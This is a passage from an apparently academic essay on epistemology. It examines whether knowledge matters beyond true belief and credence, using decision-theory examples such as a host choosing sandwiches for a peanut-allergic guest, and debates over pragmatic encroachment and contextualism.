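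Their usual comparison is with archery. A gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course, and a second blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot was skilful, but that is not why it succeeded. *Epistemic deferral, gnoseology, and intellectual ethics* (Kallestrup and Cavasin, 2025) sets out Sosa's version for beliefs. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the person formed it competently, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Knowledge, at its most basic, is apt belief. The walker who took a disguised dog for a sheep had good eyesight and was right that there was a sheep in the field, but not because of that eyesight. If succeeding through one's own ability is valuable for its own sake, then so is knowledge.

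This is an objection to premise 3. The arrow hit the target and nobody would criticise the archer, but the archer wouldn't get full credit for the hit. So we can care about something besides faults and mistakes. Kaplan could reply that the archer is just as good an archer as if there had been no wind, and the guard just as good a guard. That is true, but people sometimes want to judge a particular success rather than the person's general ability. For example, a committee about to award a prize for a chemical discovery would want to know if the chemist had worked out the right structure from a mislabelled sample.

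Deciding whether someone has knowledge does not reliably tell the committee what it needs. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago asks the first adult passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. The visitor now knows where the tower is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Duncan Pritchard argues that there can also be credit without knowledge. Suppose a driver looks at a barn and believes it is a barn. Unknown to the driver, every other "barn" in the district is just a painted front. The driver's eyesight worked perfectly, so the driver deserves credit for being right. Many philosophers have denied that the driver knows, since looking at any of the others would have led to a mistake. This second example is weaker than it used to seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one study in which over 80% of participants said that the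 person in such a case does know, and another in which most professional philosophers agreed.

Pritchard concludes that we really value achievements of the mind, and that philosophers should pay more attention to understanding, which he thinks always involves an achievement. Grimm is not persuaded. In one of Pritchard's own examples, a man comes home to find his house burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The man now understands why the house burned down, but the chief deserves most of the credit for that. Grimm also thinks that Pritchard gives up on knowledge too quickly, because Sosa requires less credit for knowledge than Greco does, and so could say that the visitor to Chicago knows where the tower is. But the less credit knowledge requires, the harder it is to explain its special value as the value of an achievement.

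Haddock and colleagues raise a different doubt. A tourist looking for the cathedral wants to hear what good it would do to know the way, and saying that knowing would be to the tourist's credit doesn't answer that. The supervisor, however, does have to assess credit, among other things. But the supervisor can ask directly whether the guard got the time right through skill, and will learn more from the answer than from being told that the guard did not know.

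### Studying knowledge anyway

Sosa has another defence, which he could use even if Kaplan were right about everything so far. As Kallestrup and Cavasin explain, he divides epistemology into what he calls gnoseology, the theory of what knowledge is, and intellectual ethics, which deals with which questions to investigate and how. Practical considerations have no place in gnoseology. Kaplan's complaint that judging whether a belief is knowledge gives inquirers no useful criticism belongs to intellectual ethics, so someone could accept it and still want to find out what knowledge is. Sosa likes to compare this with studying the standards for good coffee, which one can do without thinking that good coffee is valuable for its own sake.

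Jonathan Kvanvig has argued that the conditions philosophers add to rule out Gettier cases are so contrived that nobody could see any value in meeting them. Michael DePaul replies that a correct account of what something is need not show why it is valuable, so an analysis of knowledge might be contrived and still be correct.

Weiner thinks the question of what knowledge is has no interest unless we can say why knowledge matters. This seems too strong, since people enjoy studying many things that don't matter. Sosa's division does show that epistemologists can do their work without answering Kaplan, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to care whether a belief counts as knowledge. A person could have a perfect theory of knowledge and no reason to apply it to the guard.

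The comparison with coffee also has a weakness, as Stephen Grimm points out in a chapter summarised by Haddock and colleagues. Someone who doesn't care about coffee can ignore the standards for making it. But if we tell someone that their belief is unjustified, we mean that they ought to reconsider it, whether or not they care about the standards of epistemology. Grimm's explanation is that almost any subject may turn out to matter to somebody, so we owe it to one another to respect the truth. If he is right, practical concerns still help explain why the standards of epistemology bind anyone.

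### Checking the engines

Melchior (2023), in *The Value of Knowledge and Other Epistemic Standings*, leaves open whether knowledge is worth more than its parts, and argues that other things can be worth more than knowledge. For example, a pilot may know that her engines are working because they have worked perfectly on every previous flight and she knows from long experience that engine trouble does not come without warning. She must still check them before take-off, and we value that check more than her existing knowledge. According to Melchior, this is because a proper check would have given a different result if an engine had been faulty, whereas her experience of earlier flights would have been the same.

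The check is valuable even if the pilot is too anxious to believe the result. She then doesn't know the engines are working, because knowledge requires belief, but she has still checked them. Melchior makes similar claims about passing knowledge to others and proving something in court, and concludes that epistemologists should study many such standings and stop treating knowledge as the most important one.

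Some philosophers would reply that the pilot does not know until she has checked, because so many lives are at stake. Melchior allows that this reply might work for the pilot, but not for cases where someone tries to pass knowledge on. A scientist who fails to convince a paranoid listener still knows the result.

Melchior's claim that checking is worth more than knowing is harder to assess, because the two may not belong on a single scale. A passenger about to board needs the engines checked, while someone who is only curious whether they work might be satisfied with the pilot's experience. So the example may show only that different people need different things from the pilot. That is still enough to cast doubt on the idea that "she knows" is the highest assessment we can give. The pilot could truthfully tell an inspector that she knows the engines are working before she has looked at them.

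## Acting: whether probabilities and stakes leave knowledge anything to do

Someone who wonders whether they know something often has a decision to make. According to the standard theory of rational choice, they can make it without settling whether they know. For each option, they weight the value of each possible result by its probability, as in the umbrella example, and add up the weighted values. The total is the option's expected utility, and under the theory it is rational to choose the option with the highest total.

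### One sandwich, two guests

A host finds a sandwich in the fridge. The flatmate who made it said it was almond butter, and the host is 98% confident that it contains no peanut. There is also a cheese sandwich, which is safe but less of a treat. Two guests arrive, one who dislikes peanut and one who has a severe peanut allergy but can eat almonds.

The values below are only illustrative. A mistake costs 1 with the first guest and 1,000 with the second.

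| Option | No peanut (0.98) | Peanut (0.02) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond sandwich, first guest | 10 | −1 | 9.78 |
| Almond sandwich, allergic guest | 10 | −1,000 | −10.2 |
| Cheese sandwich, either guest | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the first guest, the almond sandwich has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1 = 9.78, well above the cheese sandwich's 5. If c is the host's credence that there is no peanut, the almond sandwich is the better choice whenever 10c − (1 − c) > 5, which means whenever c is above 6/11, or about 0.55.

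For the allergic guest, the expected value of serving the sandwiches is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so the host should serve cheese. The sandwiches are now as good as the cheese when 10c − 1,000(1 − c) = 5, which gives c = 1005/1010, or about 0.995. The host would need to reduce the chance of peanut from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 200.

### Why knowledge seems to drop out

The host worked all this out without asking whether anyone knew what was in the sandwich, which suggests a general argument. The probabilities and payoffs fix the expected utility of each option, and the expected utilities fix which option is best. So once people have the probabilities and payoffs, learning whether they know something can't change what they should do. The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects this approach, which he says "doesn't really have any place for knowledge in its theory of action" (*Interests*,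 Weatherson 2024).

A second host's flatmate also said the sandwich was almond butter, but had picked up the wrong jar and used peanut. A neighbour then ate that sandwich and left an almond one in its place. The second host is right by luck and doesn't know that the sandwich contains no peanut. The first host does know, if anyone can know such a thing on a flatmate's word. But both hosts have the same evidence and the same credence, so each should give the almond sandwich to the guest who dislikes peanut but not to the guest with the allergy.

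Someone else's judgment that a person knows something can still be informative. If a cook who saw the jar tells the host "You know there's no peanut in that", the host should become more confident that there is none, because nobody can know a falsehood. But "There's no peanut in that" would have helped just as much. The host also can't become more confident by reflecting on whether they know, because they would already have to be sure there is no peanut to be sure of knowing it.

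### Scepticism without knowledge

In *Credence-First Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) makes a related proposal about scepticism. Philosophers usually describe sceptics as people who deny that we know something, for instance that we are not dreaming. Schwitzgebel recommends describing them as people with a relatively low credence in it. Most of us are virtually certain that we are awake, with a credence of, say, 99.999999%. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that they are dreaming has a low credence by comparison, and so counts as a moderate sceptic.

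His reason is that arguments about knowledge distract people from what they wanted to find out. If knowledge requires perfect certainty, a believer can get an atheist to admit that he doesn't know there is no God, but neither has learned anything about whether God exists. Someone who wonders whether they are dreaming would do better to ask whether dreams can be as rich and detailed as waking life.

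Low credences can also affect what people do. Schwitzgebel says that if he thought there was a 0.1% chance he was dreaming, he might spread his arms to see whether he could fly, as long as he had nothing better to do and nobody was watching. This is the sandwich calculation again. A tiny chance of flying isn't worth much, but he would lose almost nothing by trying.

Clayton Littlejohn, another philosopher, objected in a comment on the post. Suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard sing "Happy Birthday" to a sick inmate, and all we know about Agnes is that she was in the yard. Our credence that she sang should be 0.99, but anyone who wondered whether she sang will still wonder. Other information might satisfy that curiosity even if it lowered the credence. Schwitzgebel replied that he found the matter "quite a thorny tangle". The example suggests that people sometimes want more from an inquiry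 than a high credence. It doesn't show that they need more in order to act, since someone baking a biscuit for each singer can sensibly bake one for Agnes.

### Drawing up the table

So far the host has been given a table with two states, "peanut" and "no peanut", and a number in every box. Weatherson's *Knowledge: A Human Interest Story* (2024) discusses what entitles anyone to use such a table.

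In his example, Ragnar is deciding how to get to work. Walking is worth 5 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while the bus is worth 4 if it stays dry and 3 if it rains. The probability of rain is 0.4, so walking has an expected utility of 3 and the bus has 3.6. Ragnar should take the bus, even though it probably won't rain and walking is better if it doesn't.

Weatherson lists ten ways this table could misdescribe Ragnar's situation. The payoffs or the probabilities could be wrong. The table could leave out an option, such as driving, or include an unavailable one, such as taking the bus when the company has cancelled it. It could lump together walking with an umbrella and walking without one, or pointlessly separate walking in a red shirt from walking in a blue one. The last four mistakes are the same as these four, but about states rather than options. For instance, the table has no column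 for an ice storm.

Leaving a column out of the table can change which option has the higher expected value. Suppose that the chance of an ice storm is 0.1, which leaves 0.4 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather. In an ice storm, walking is worth 0, but the bus gets stuck for hours and is worth −10. Walking now has an expected value of 2.5, and the bus has 2.2. The original arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that there would be no ice storm.

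Weatherson says that Ragnar may leave out the ice storm if he knows there won't be one, a principle he calls Knowledge Allows Exclusion. An earlier paper, *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* (Weatherson 2012), applies the same idea to the payoffs, so that people may write a figure in a box only if they know it is correct. On this view, the host was already relying on knowledge. The host took for granted that the cheese was safe and that the second guest had an allergy, and the sums would have been worthless otherwise.

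It isn't enough for a decision table to be accurate. In the 2012 paper, Alice is holding a token. Her decision table lists a $1,000 win if she puts it on the table in front of her and nothing if she puts it in her pocket. The token is a $1,000 casino chip, the table in front of her is a roulette table, and putting the chip down means betting on 28, which has a 1 in 38 chance of coming up. Both entries are true because 28 will come up, but Alice has no way of knowing that. The bet is still foolish, and it would be just as foolish if she felt sure of winning. Weatherson concludes that she can't use her decision table because she doesn't know that it is accurate.

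Alice also has no good reason to believe it is accurate, so the example doesn't show that she needs knowledge rather than justified true belief. Weatherson admits that clear counterexamples to this weaker requirement are hard to find. He prefers knowledge because he thinks it's a more natural category than justified true belief, and so more likely to be what people have in mind when they present a decision in a table.

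That is a weak reason for Ragnar to care. Suppose he rules out an ice storm because he has read the forecast in what looks like today's newspaper. The paper is last year's, but today's forecast happens to be the same. Ragnar has a justified true belief that there will be no ice storm, but he doesn't know that there won't be one. He has still drawn up his table sensibly, and it will serve him well. Kaplan thinks that nothing knowledge adds to justified true belief is worth caring about. He could accept nearly everything Weatherson says about tables, replacing "knowledge" with "justified true belief" throughout.

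Weatherson's main argument for the principle comes from game theory. Two ice-cream sellers each choose one of five spots along a beach without seeing the other's choice. There are two customers at each spot, and everyone buys from the nearer van. The spot next to an end always sells more than the end itself, so a sensible seller never picks an end. The middle doesn't always beat the spot beside it, because if the rival is at the near end, the middle sells seven ice creams and the spot beside it eight. But a seller who knows that the rival is sensible can rule out the rival picking either end, and then the middle is best whatever the rival does. Weatherson thinks this reasoning is obviously good, and that it would be a fallacy if knowing that something won't happen didn't allow people to rule it out.

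The example shows that people may reason in this way, but not that they have to. A seller in the middle sells one ice cream fewer than they would at the spot beside it if the rival is at the end nearer that spot, and one more if the rival is anywhere else. So a seller who thinks, of each end, that the rival is probably not there should choose the middle without crossing anything off.

### Whether high credence could do the same job

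Perhaps people can leave a possibility out of the decision table when they are confident enough that it is false, even if they aren't absolutely certain. *Overture* (Weatherson 2024) considers someone planning a meal for friends, who has to start from facts about what is in the kitchen and what the friends like. The planner could hardly begin if they could use only facts they were absolutely certain of.

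No lower credence works for every decision either. Weatherson ignores a 1 in 500 chance of a shower on a fine day with a clear forecast. But about 1 house in 500 has a fire each year, and it would be absurd to ignore that chance when deciding whether to buy fire insurance.

A better proposal is that people may leave a possibility out of their decision table if it is in fact false and treating it as certainly false wouldn't change their decision. Weatherson replies with the case of Luc, who has $1,000 and can bet $10 on a roulette number to win $400, with odds of 37 to 1 against him. Each extra dollar matters a little less to him than the one before, so winning would do him only about 36.5 times as much good as losing would do him harm. He should therefore refuse the bet, but only just. He should also refuse it if he is certain to lose, and he will in fact lose, so the proposal lets him leave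 winning out of his table. Weatherson thinks this badly misrepresents the decision, because Luc should accept a bet of $1 to win $40, and a table without a column for winning wouldn't show that.

Someone who only wants Luc to choose correctly could dismiss this, since he does refuse the bet. But the proposal has a more practical fault. To find out whether leaving out a possibility would change the decision, Luc has to include it in his calculation, and by then he has nothing to gain from leaving it out.

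One could also leave nothing out by giving every decision table a last column for "none of the above". Weatherson imagines planning a Super Bowl party where the payoffs depend on which of the 32 American football teams wins. The extra column would cover both the league cancelling the season, which would make the party a disaster, and a new team joining halfway through and winning, which would make it a triumph. The planner can't assign this column a payoff without estimating how likely each of these is, and has no sensible way to do that.

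Weatherson also thinks that probabilities can't explain some choices. In *Interests*, a player wins $50 for picking a true sentence. The options are "two plus two is four" and "thirteen times seventeen is 221". On the usual rules, every truth of arithmetic has a probability of 1, so both choices have an expected value of $50. But it would be silly to pick the second, since people make mistakes in multiplication. The usual rules don't explain this, and knowledge doesn't obviously explain it either, because someone who has just done the multiplication carefully would ordinarily count as knowing both answers. A theory that let people be slightly unsure of their arithmetic would explain the choice better.

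### Credences about the table

The host assigned −1,000 to giving the allergic guest peanut, but the allergy might be milder than the guest thinks. The host could allow for this with a credence of 0.9 that the value of a mistake is −1,000 and 0.1 that it is only −10, which makes the expected value of a mistake −901. The almond sandwich is still a bad idea. But the host has now assigned two new values and two new credences without asking how sure of them to be. Answering that question would produce more numbers, and the host could ask the same about those.

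The table also grows quickly, because every yes-or-no question the host leaves open doubles the number of columns. Ten open questions make 1,024 columns, and twenty make more than a million. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, point out that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, saw this problem and concluded that people have to treat some uncertain consequences as if they were certain.

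A defender of credences can answer that a mind without limits wouldn't have this problem. It would have a credence in every complete way the world might be, and each such way would determine all the payoffs. It would act on those credences without needing further credences about them. Weatherson can hardly object to that last step, because he similarly holds that people can use a table they know to be accurate without knowing that they know it. So the regress shows that human beings can't make all their choices by calculating expected utility from scratch, but it doesn't refute expected utility as an account of which choice is best.

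Weatherson has a stronger argument about where credences come from. The host is 98% confident because the flatmate said "almond butter", and takes it for granted that the flatmate said so. Under the standard rule, people who learn something should rule out every possibility in which it is false and adjust their other credences to fit. Ruling out a possibility means crossing a column off the table. So a theory that begins with credences needs an account of what people may take for granted, and Weatherson thinks they may take something as evidence only if they know it.

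Another rule, Jeffrey conditionalisation, allows experience to change a credence without making anything certain. Weatherson says that he has never learned the exact probability of something without also learning something else for sure. That seems right about the flatmate's words but less convincing about a glimpse of the sandwich in a dim fridge, which might leave the host a little more worried about peanut without the host learning any particular fact.

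If Weatherson is right about evidence, knowledge affects the host's decision by affecting the probabilities. That would refute the claim that knowledge makes no difference to action, but it wouldn't change the original calculation. The host would need to know what the flatmate said, but not whether the sandwich contained peanut.

### When to stop calculating

In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD before the shop closes. The express train costs $3 and gets him there on time. The other train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop near the shop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. On average the cheaper train will cost him $4.50, so he takes the express. He ignores the chance that the fares have gone up, that the train is running late, or that someone will rob him on the way. He wouldn't have time to consider every possibility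 before the shop closes.

He can't always start by working out what to ignore, either, because that calculation has its own long list of possibilities. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic tendencies to treat some uncertain things as true, and that these tendencies must stop when a mistake would obviously be serious. They think believing something consists at least partly in having such a tendency. If so, limited minds need beliefs as well as credences. But people can have this tendency about something false, so the need to stop calculating doesn't by itself mean they need knowledge.

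In *Ties* (Weatherson 2024), a shopper called David buys chickpeas, milk and eggs. He takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Any of the cans could be contaminated, but this is very rare and he can't do much to find out. Looking at the eggs takes a few seconds and sometimes saves him from buying broken ones. So he should assume the chickpeas are safe, but he shouldn't assume the eggs are whole until he has looked. He doesn't have to calculate this in the shop, as long as his habits match what a good calculation would have recommended.

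Weatherson says that David knows the chickpeas are safe but, before he opens the carton, doesn't know that the eggs are whole. But David could decide what to check without being told whether he knows either of these things. He needs to know roughly how often cans are contaminated and eggs are broken, and how much trouble it is to check. Weatherson himself uses the fact that it is sensible to ignore the possibility of contaminated cans to help explain why David can know that the chickpeas are safe.

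This order matters in the case of the allergic guest. Under Knowledge Allows Exclusion, a host who knows that there is no peanut in the sandwich may cross off the "peanut" column. Only the 10 and the 5 are left, so by this principle the host should serve the almond sandwich even though it might kill the guest. Thomas Blackson raised a similar objection with two drugs that relieve a minor complaint equally well. Both occasionally kill people, but one does so much less often. A patient who knows that neither will be fatal could cross off death and pick either drug, although the safer one is clearly the better choice.

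In *Reply to Blackson*, Weatherson (2016) answers that the patient doesn't know that the riskier drug won't be fatal, because what people know depends partly on the choices they face. He adds that if the patient later learned that the riskier drug kills only people with a different blood type, they could sensibly switch to it and explain that they now knew it was harmless to them. But they could just as sensibly explain that the drug had turned out to be safer than the other one.

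This answer saves the principle but makes it harder to use. A host deciding whether to cross off the "peanut" column can't first settle whether they know that there is no peanut and then consider who is coming to lunch. They have to consider the guest's allergy, and how easy it would be to ring the flatmate, before they can tell whether they know, and by then they already have everything they need to choose the cheese.

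## Theories on which the stakes help decide who knows

Some philosophers hold that people know something only if they are in a position to act on it. On this view, anyone who says that the host knows there is no peanut in the sandwich has already implied that the host may serve it. A host who has worked out which sandwich to serve seems to have no use for a verdict on whether anyone knows what is in it, but these philosophers reply that the verdict was already about that choice. Their view also implies that whether the host knows can depend on whether a guest is allergic to peanuts.

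### The bank cases

The best-known examples are a pair of stories that the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992, which Wu (2023) quotes in *Are Folks Purists or Pragmatic Encroachers?* In both, a couple drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to pay in their wages and see long queues inside. The husband suggests coming back on Saturday morning. In the first story, it doesn't much matter when the money goes in. His wife says lots of banks close on Saturdays, and he answers that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the second story, they have just written a large cheque, which will bounce unless the money is in their account by Monday morning. His wife reminds him of this, adds that banks sometimes change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open. He is as confident as in the first story, but he says he doesn't know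 and had better go in and check.

Both answers sound right, although the husband has the same evidence in both stories. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment say that he knows in the first story but not in the second, because in the second a mistake would have worse consequences for him. Contextualists say that the word "know" expresses a higher standard in the second conversation than in the first. Purists hold that only things that bear on whether a belief is true, such as evidence and reliability, affect whether someone knows. A purist can accept contextualism, but one who doesn't will say that the husband knows in both stories or in neither, and that the cheque changes only what he may responsibly do or say.

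### From knowing to relying

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended pragmatic encroachment since 2002. In their view, the most basic point is that people can rely on what they know. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, set out an argument from this principle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who knows a claim has strong enough evidence to rely on it.
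2. Evidence that is strong enough for knowledge when little is at stake may be too weak to rely on when a lot is at stake.
3. So whether someone knows a claim can vary with the stakes.

Their original example takes place at a railway station in Boston, and Kim (2017) retells it in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*. Jeremy is going on holiday and idly asks a man whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. The man says that it does, and that someone told him so when he bought his ticket. Matt, who urgently needs to get to Foxboro, overhears them. Jeremy can take it for granted that the train stops there, but Matt should ask someone else before he gets on. If Jeremy knows that the train stops at Foxboro, and people can rely on what they know, then Matt doesn't know it, although he heard what Jeremy heard. Unlike the argument from the bank cases, this one doesn't depend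 on what anyone in the story says about knowing.

One way to avoid the view that knowledge depends on the stakes is to say that knowledge requires certainty. Any evidence good enough for knowledge would then be good enough for Matt too. But Jeremy, who has only a stranger's word, wouldn't know where the train stops, and people would know very little in general. Fantl and McGrath say they would gladly give up the view that knowledge depends on the stakes if anyone could defend such a strict standard. They don't think anyone has, so they reluctantly accept pragmatic encroachment.

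In 2002 they explained relying on a claim in terms of choices. The gap between the person's evidence and certainty must make no difference to what the person should do, a condition philosophers call practical adequacy. Stated using expected utility, a person knows a claim only if the option that is best given their actual credences is also best assuming the claim is true.

The host in the previous section was 98% confident that there was no peanut in the almond sandwich. The table shows the test applied to each guest, and then to a lunch with both guests and enough sandwiches of both kinds.

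| Who is at lunch | Best choice given the host's credence | Best choice if there is no peanut | Does the host pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest who dislikes peanut | Almond (9.78 against 5) | Almond (10 against 5) | Yes |
| Guest with the allergy | Cheese (5 against −10.2) | Almond (10 against 5) | No |
| Both guests | Almond for the first, cheese for the second (14.78) | Almond for both (20) | No |

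The host fails the test with the allergic guest, and so doesn't know that there is no peanut. The host passes with the other guest, but passing is not enough for knowledge. A host with a credence of 0.56 would also pass, and nobody would say that this host knew. The test can therefore show only that people lack knowledge.

The last row is a problem for the view, held by Hawthorne and Stanley, that people should act only on what they know. When both guests are there, the host fails the test and so doesn't know that there is no peanut. But the host should still give the first guest the almond sandwich, since the other guest's allergy makes it no worse for the first. Kim reports a related problem raised by Baron Reed and DeRose. If someone can be in two practical situations at once, it seems to follow that they both know and don't know the same thing. Treating the whole lunch as one decision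 avoids this contradiction, but the test's verdict then no longer fits each guest.

### Interests and evidence

Weatherson states a similar condition in terms of questions. People who become interested in a new question stop knowing a claim if their evidence alone supports one answer but their evidence plus the claim supports another. For example, the host's evidence alone supports serving the allergic guest cheese, but adding the claim that there is no peanut supports serving almond. A host who becomes interested in what to serve this guest therefore stops knowing that there is no peanut.

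Weatherson used to think that this was the full explanation. He still thinks it is true, but now says it doesn't explain much, because a person's interests can also affect what evidence they have. In his example, Parveen sees her old friend Rahul across a restaurant. The light isn't perfect and she is surprised to see him, but we would normally count the fact that he is there as part of her evidence. She then plays the $50 true-sentence game from the previous section, and has to choose between "Two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in this restaurant". She should obviously pick the sum. But if Rahul's presence were part of her evidence, both choices would be certain to win and she could pick either. Weatherson concludes that Rahul's presence stops being part of her evidence once she is playing the game.

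This makes pragmatic encroachment harder to define. Philosophers usually define it by comparing people who have the same evidence but different stakes. Roeber's *How to Argue for Pragmatic Encroachment* defines it using changes in a person's interests that don't affect how likely the belief is to be true, either from the person's own point of view or from a more objective one. If Weatherson is right, neither definition covers Parveen, because her evidence changes when the game begins. To include her, we could compare people who have seen, heard and remembered the same things, and leave open whether they have the same evidence.

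The argument that knowledge makes no difference to action began with fixed probabilities and payoffs. But if what counts as Parveen's evidence depends on what she might win or lose, we can't settle the probabilities before we consider the payoffs.

Weatherson then needs to say when a claim stops being part of someone's evidence. He considers a bet that wins 1 if a claim is true and loses 100 if it is false. The rest of the person's evidence makes the claim 90% likely. Taking the bet is worth 1 if the claim is part of the evidence, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 if it isn't. The average of the two is −4.05, which is worse than the 0 from declining, so the claim isn't part of the evidence.

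Weatherson admits that taking the average is barely better than arbitrary, but he supports it by imagining a game between the person and an ideal interpreter, who tries to assign the person whatever evidence would make their choice rational. The two match if the person takes the bet and the interpreter counts the claim as evidence, or if the person declines and the interpreter doesn't count it. Real people are never quite sure what their evidence is, and he argues that a rational player who is unsure of the payoffs will choose the safer option, declining. This gives a principled answer in simple cases like Parveen's. But nobody in a restaurant could use it to find out what they know, and they would have to work out the value of the bet twice to apply the formula.

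### Changing the word instead

Contextualists can explain the bank cases without saying that the husband loses any knowledge when his wife mentions the cheque. On their view, "know" works a little like "tall". A man can be tall by the standards of a school but not by those of a basketball team, even though his height is the same.

DeRose's strongest evidence comes from what people say about whether others know something. In a story that Kim summarises, three colleagues, Thelma, Louise and Lena, have a small bet on whether John is at work that day. They stop at the office, see his hat on his door, and hear someone mention him as if he were there. Thelma goes to collect her winnings, and when someone asks her whether Lena knows that John was in, Thelma says yes. The police, who are investigating a serious crime, then stop Louise and ask whether Lena might know that John was in. Louise says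 no, because Lena saw only what Louise saw. Both answers sound true, although Lena's evidence and situation are the same in each case.

A theory on which only Lena's stakes affect what she knows can't explain this, but contextualists can, because the police need a higher standard than the office bet does. Contextualists can also explain well how judgments about knowledge help people. Thelma's colleague wants to know whether to pay up, and the police want to know whether Lena would make a good witness. On the contextualist view, the standard for "know" differs between the two conversations because the speakers need different things from the word.

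But contextualism makes it harder to pass on a verdict about who knows. If the colleague later tells the police that, according to Thelma, Lena knows that John was in, they could take this to mean that Lena's word is good enough for a criminal inquiry, when Thelma meant only that it was good enough to settle a bet. On this view, the police need to find out what standard Thelma had in mind, and they might learn more by asking what Lena saw.

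### What purists say about the cheque

Purists explain in several ways why the husband in the second story should go into the bank and why it sounds right for him to say he doesn't know. One explanation is that "I know" would be true but misleading, because his wife would take it to mean that they could safely go home. Jennifer Nagel suggests that people with a lot at stake think harder before they settle a question and end up less confident. The husband might then lack knowledge because he no longer fully believes that the bank will be open. Her suggestion could explain many real cases, but DeRose stipulates that the husband is just as confident as before. It also doesn't explain Louise's answer about Lena, who has no new reason to lose confidence.

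Williamson thinks Matt can know that the train stops at Foxboro without being in a position to know that he knows it. When the stakes are high, we judge people more harshly for relying on something without knowing that they know it. Jeremy may be in the same position as Matt, but nobody minds him relying on his belief because he doesn't care where the train stops. On this view, Matt can know that the train stops at Foxboro even if he should check.

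In other cases, it also seems clear that someone knows something but shouldn't rely on it. Kim's example is a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart and knows she is to remove the left kidney. It still seems reasonable for her to look at the chart again before she starts. Reed imagines a psychological study in which someone who knows a lot about birds wins a jellybean for each correct answer. The first question is whether hawks are raptors, and the person knows they are. In a second version, a wrong answer also brings an unbearable electric shock. The person should refuse to answer, since a jellybean isn't worth even a tiny risk of that, but they still seem to know that hawks are raptors.

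Roeber used to think that such cases left purism in a strong position, but he now argues that the electric shocks help the other side. In the second version, the person knows that if hawks are raptors, saying "yes" will win a jellybean and every other option will bring either nothing or a shock. If they also know that hawks are raptors, they can deduce that saying "yes" will have the best results. It seems permissible to choose an option you know will have the best results. But it isn't permissible for this person to say "yes", so they don't know that hawks are raptors.

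The argument depends on whether people may always choose the option that they know will have the best results. Roeber finds this plausible because people care about good results, and care about expected results only when they have to guess. Purists can answer that if knowledge doesn't require certainty, someone who knows the answer may still be slightly unsure. Suppose the person is 99.9% sure, the jellybean is worth 1, and the shock is worth −10,000. Saying "yes" then has an expected utility of about −9, compared with 0 for refusing. A purist who starts from these numbers has no reason to grant Roeber's premise. Someone who finds the premise obvious will conclude that the bird expert doesn't know. Both sides agree that the expert should keep quiet, but neither can use the case to persuade the other.

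In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines another way to keep purism. On this view, whatever people know is well enough supported to be one of their reasons for acting, but other things can defeat that reason. A purist could say that the host knows there is no peanut, and that this is a reason to serve the almond sandwich, but that the risk to the guest defeats it. This keeps a link between knowledge and action, but the host then has to look for anything that might defeat the reason, which means thinking about the allergy and the remaining chance of peanut. If this is how knowledge bears on action, what the host should do still depends mostly on the stakes and probabilities.

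### Whether the verdict comes too late

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment promised to show that knowledge verdicts are useful in making decisions. But the practical-adequacy test has the same problem as Weatherson's principle about decision tables. To apply the test, we must first find the best choice given the host's actual credence. The host should make that choice anyway, so the verdict doesn't help the host decide.

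Defenders can answer that the test describes what makes someone a knower, and that people don't have to apply it to find out whether they know something. People can usually tell whether they know their own address without calculating anything. But defenders then have to explain how a host could tell that they know there is no peanut without first considering the guest's allergy.

Habit is the most promising explanation. An experienced host with the automatic tendencies that Ross and Schroeder describe might feel comfortable about the first guest's plate and uneasy about the second's before calculating anything. That unease could well protect the second guest, but the host could act on it without asking whether they know what is in the sandwich. The thought "I don't know that there's no peanut" would add little to the unease.

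Recognizing that one doesn't know something also wouldn't settle what to do next. Matt doesn't know that the train stops at Foxboro, so he should ask someone. The host doesn't know that there is no peanut in the food, but can serve cheese instead. To decide between checking and choosing a safer option, they have to weigh the drawbacks of each, which the verdict about knowledge was supposed to make unnecessary.

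A better answer is that a verdict can help people who had no part in reaching it. Suppose a restaurant's chef reads the supplier's certificates for a sauce, considers how careful the supplier has been in the past, and remembers that some diners have severe allergies. The chef then tells the waiters, "We know there are no nuts in this." The waiters have never seen the certificates and couldn't put a sensible number on the risk, but they can now serve the sauce to anyone. If the chef had said "I'm 99.9% sure", each waiter would have had to work out whether that was sure enough for each diner. The chef had to make that judgement before reaching the verdict, so the verdict didn't help the chef decide, but it lets the waiters act without making the judgement themselves.

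This is a real use for knowledge verdicts, and pragmatic encroachment explains it better than simple purism does. If the chef could know that the sauce had no nuts without having evidence good enough for allergic diners, the waiters would still have to ask whether it was safe for those diners. But the chef could have said "You can serve this to anyone, including people with allergies," which would have helped the waiters just as much and been harder to misunderstand. So the example supports the claim that verdicts are useful as answers to purpose questions, but it doesn't show that the waiters need a verdict about knowledge as well as an answer to their own question.

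The chef also has to consider the right people. Suppose the chef considered only diners who dislike nuts, and thought a weak assurance from the supplier was good enough for them. A waiter who passed the chef's verdict on to an allergic diner could kill that diner. Other people can't safely use a verdict that depends only on what is at stake for the person who reached it.

### Whose stakes count

For Hawthorne and Stanley, whether a person knows something depends partly on that person's own stakes. This fits the bank cases, but it gives an odd result when that person has little to lose and somebody else has a lot. Suppose we have to deposit an important cheque, and an acquaintance with nothing at stake tells us that the bank opened on a Saturday two months ago. Most people would hesitate to say that she knows it will open this Saturday. Hawthorne and Stanley have to explain this hesitation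 as a mistake, for example by saying that we project our own worries onto her.

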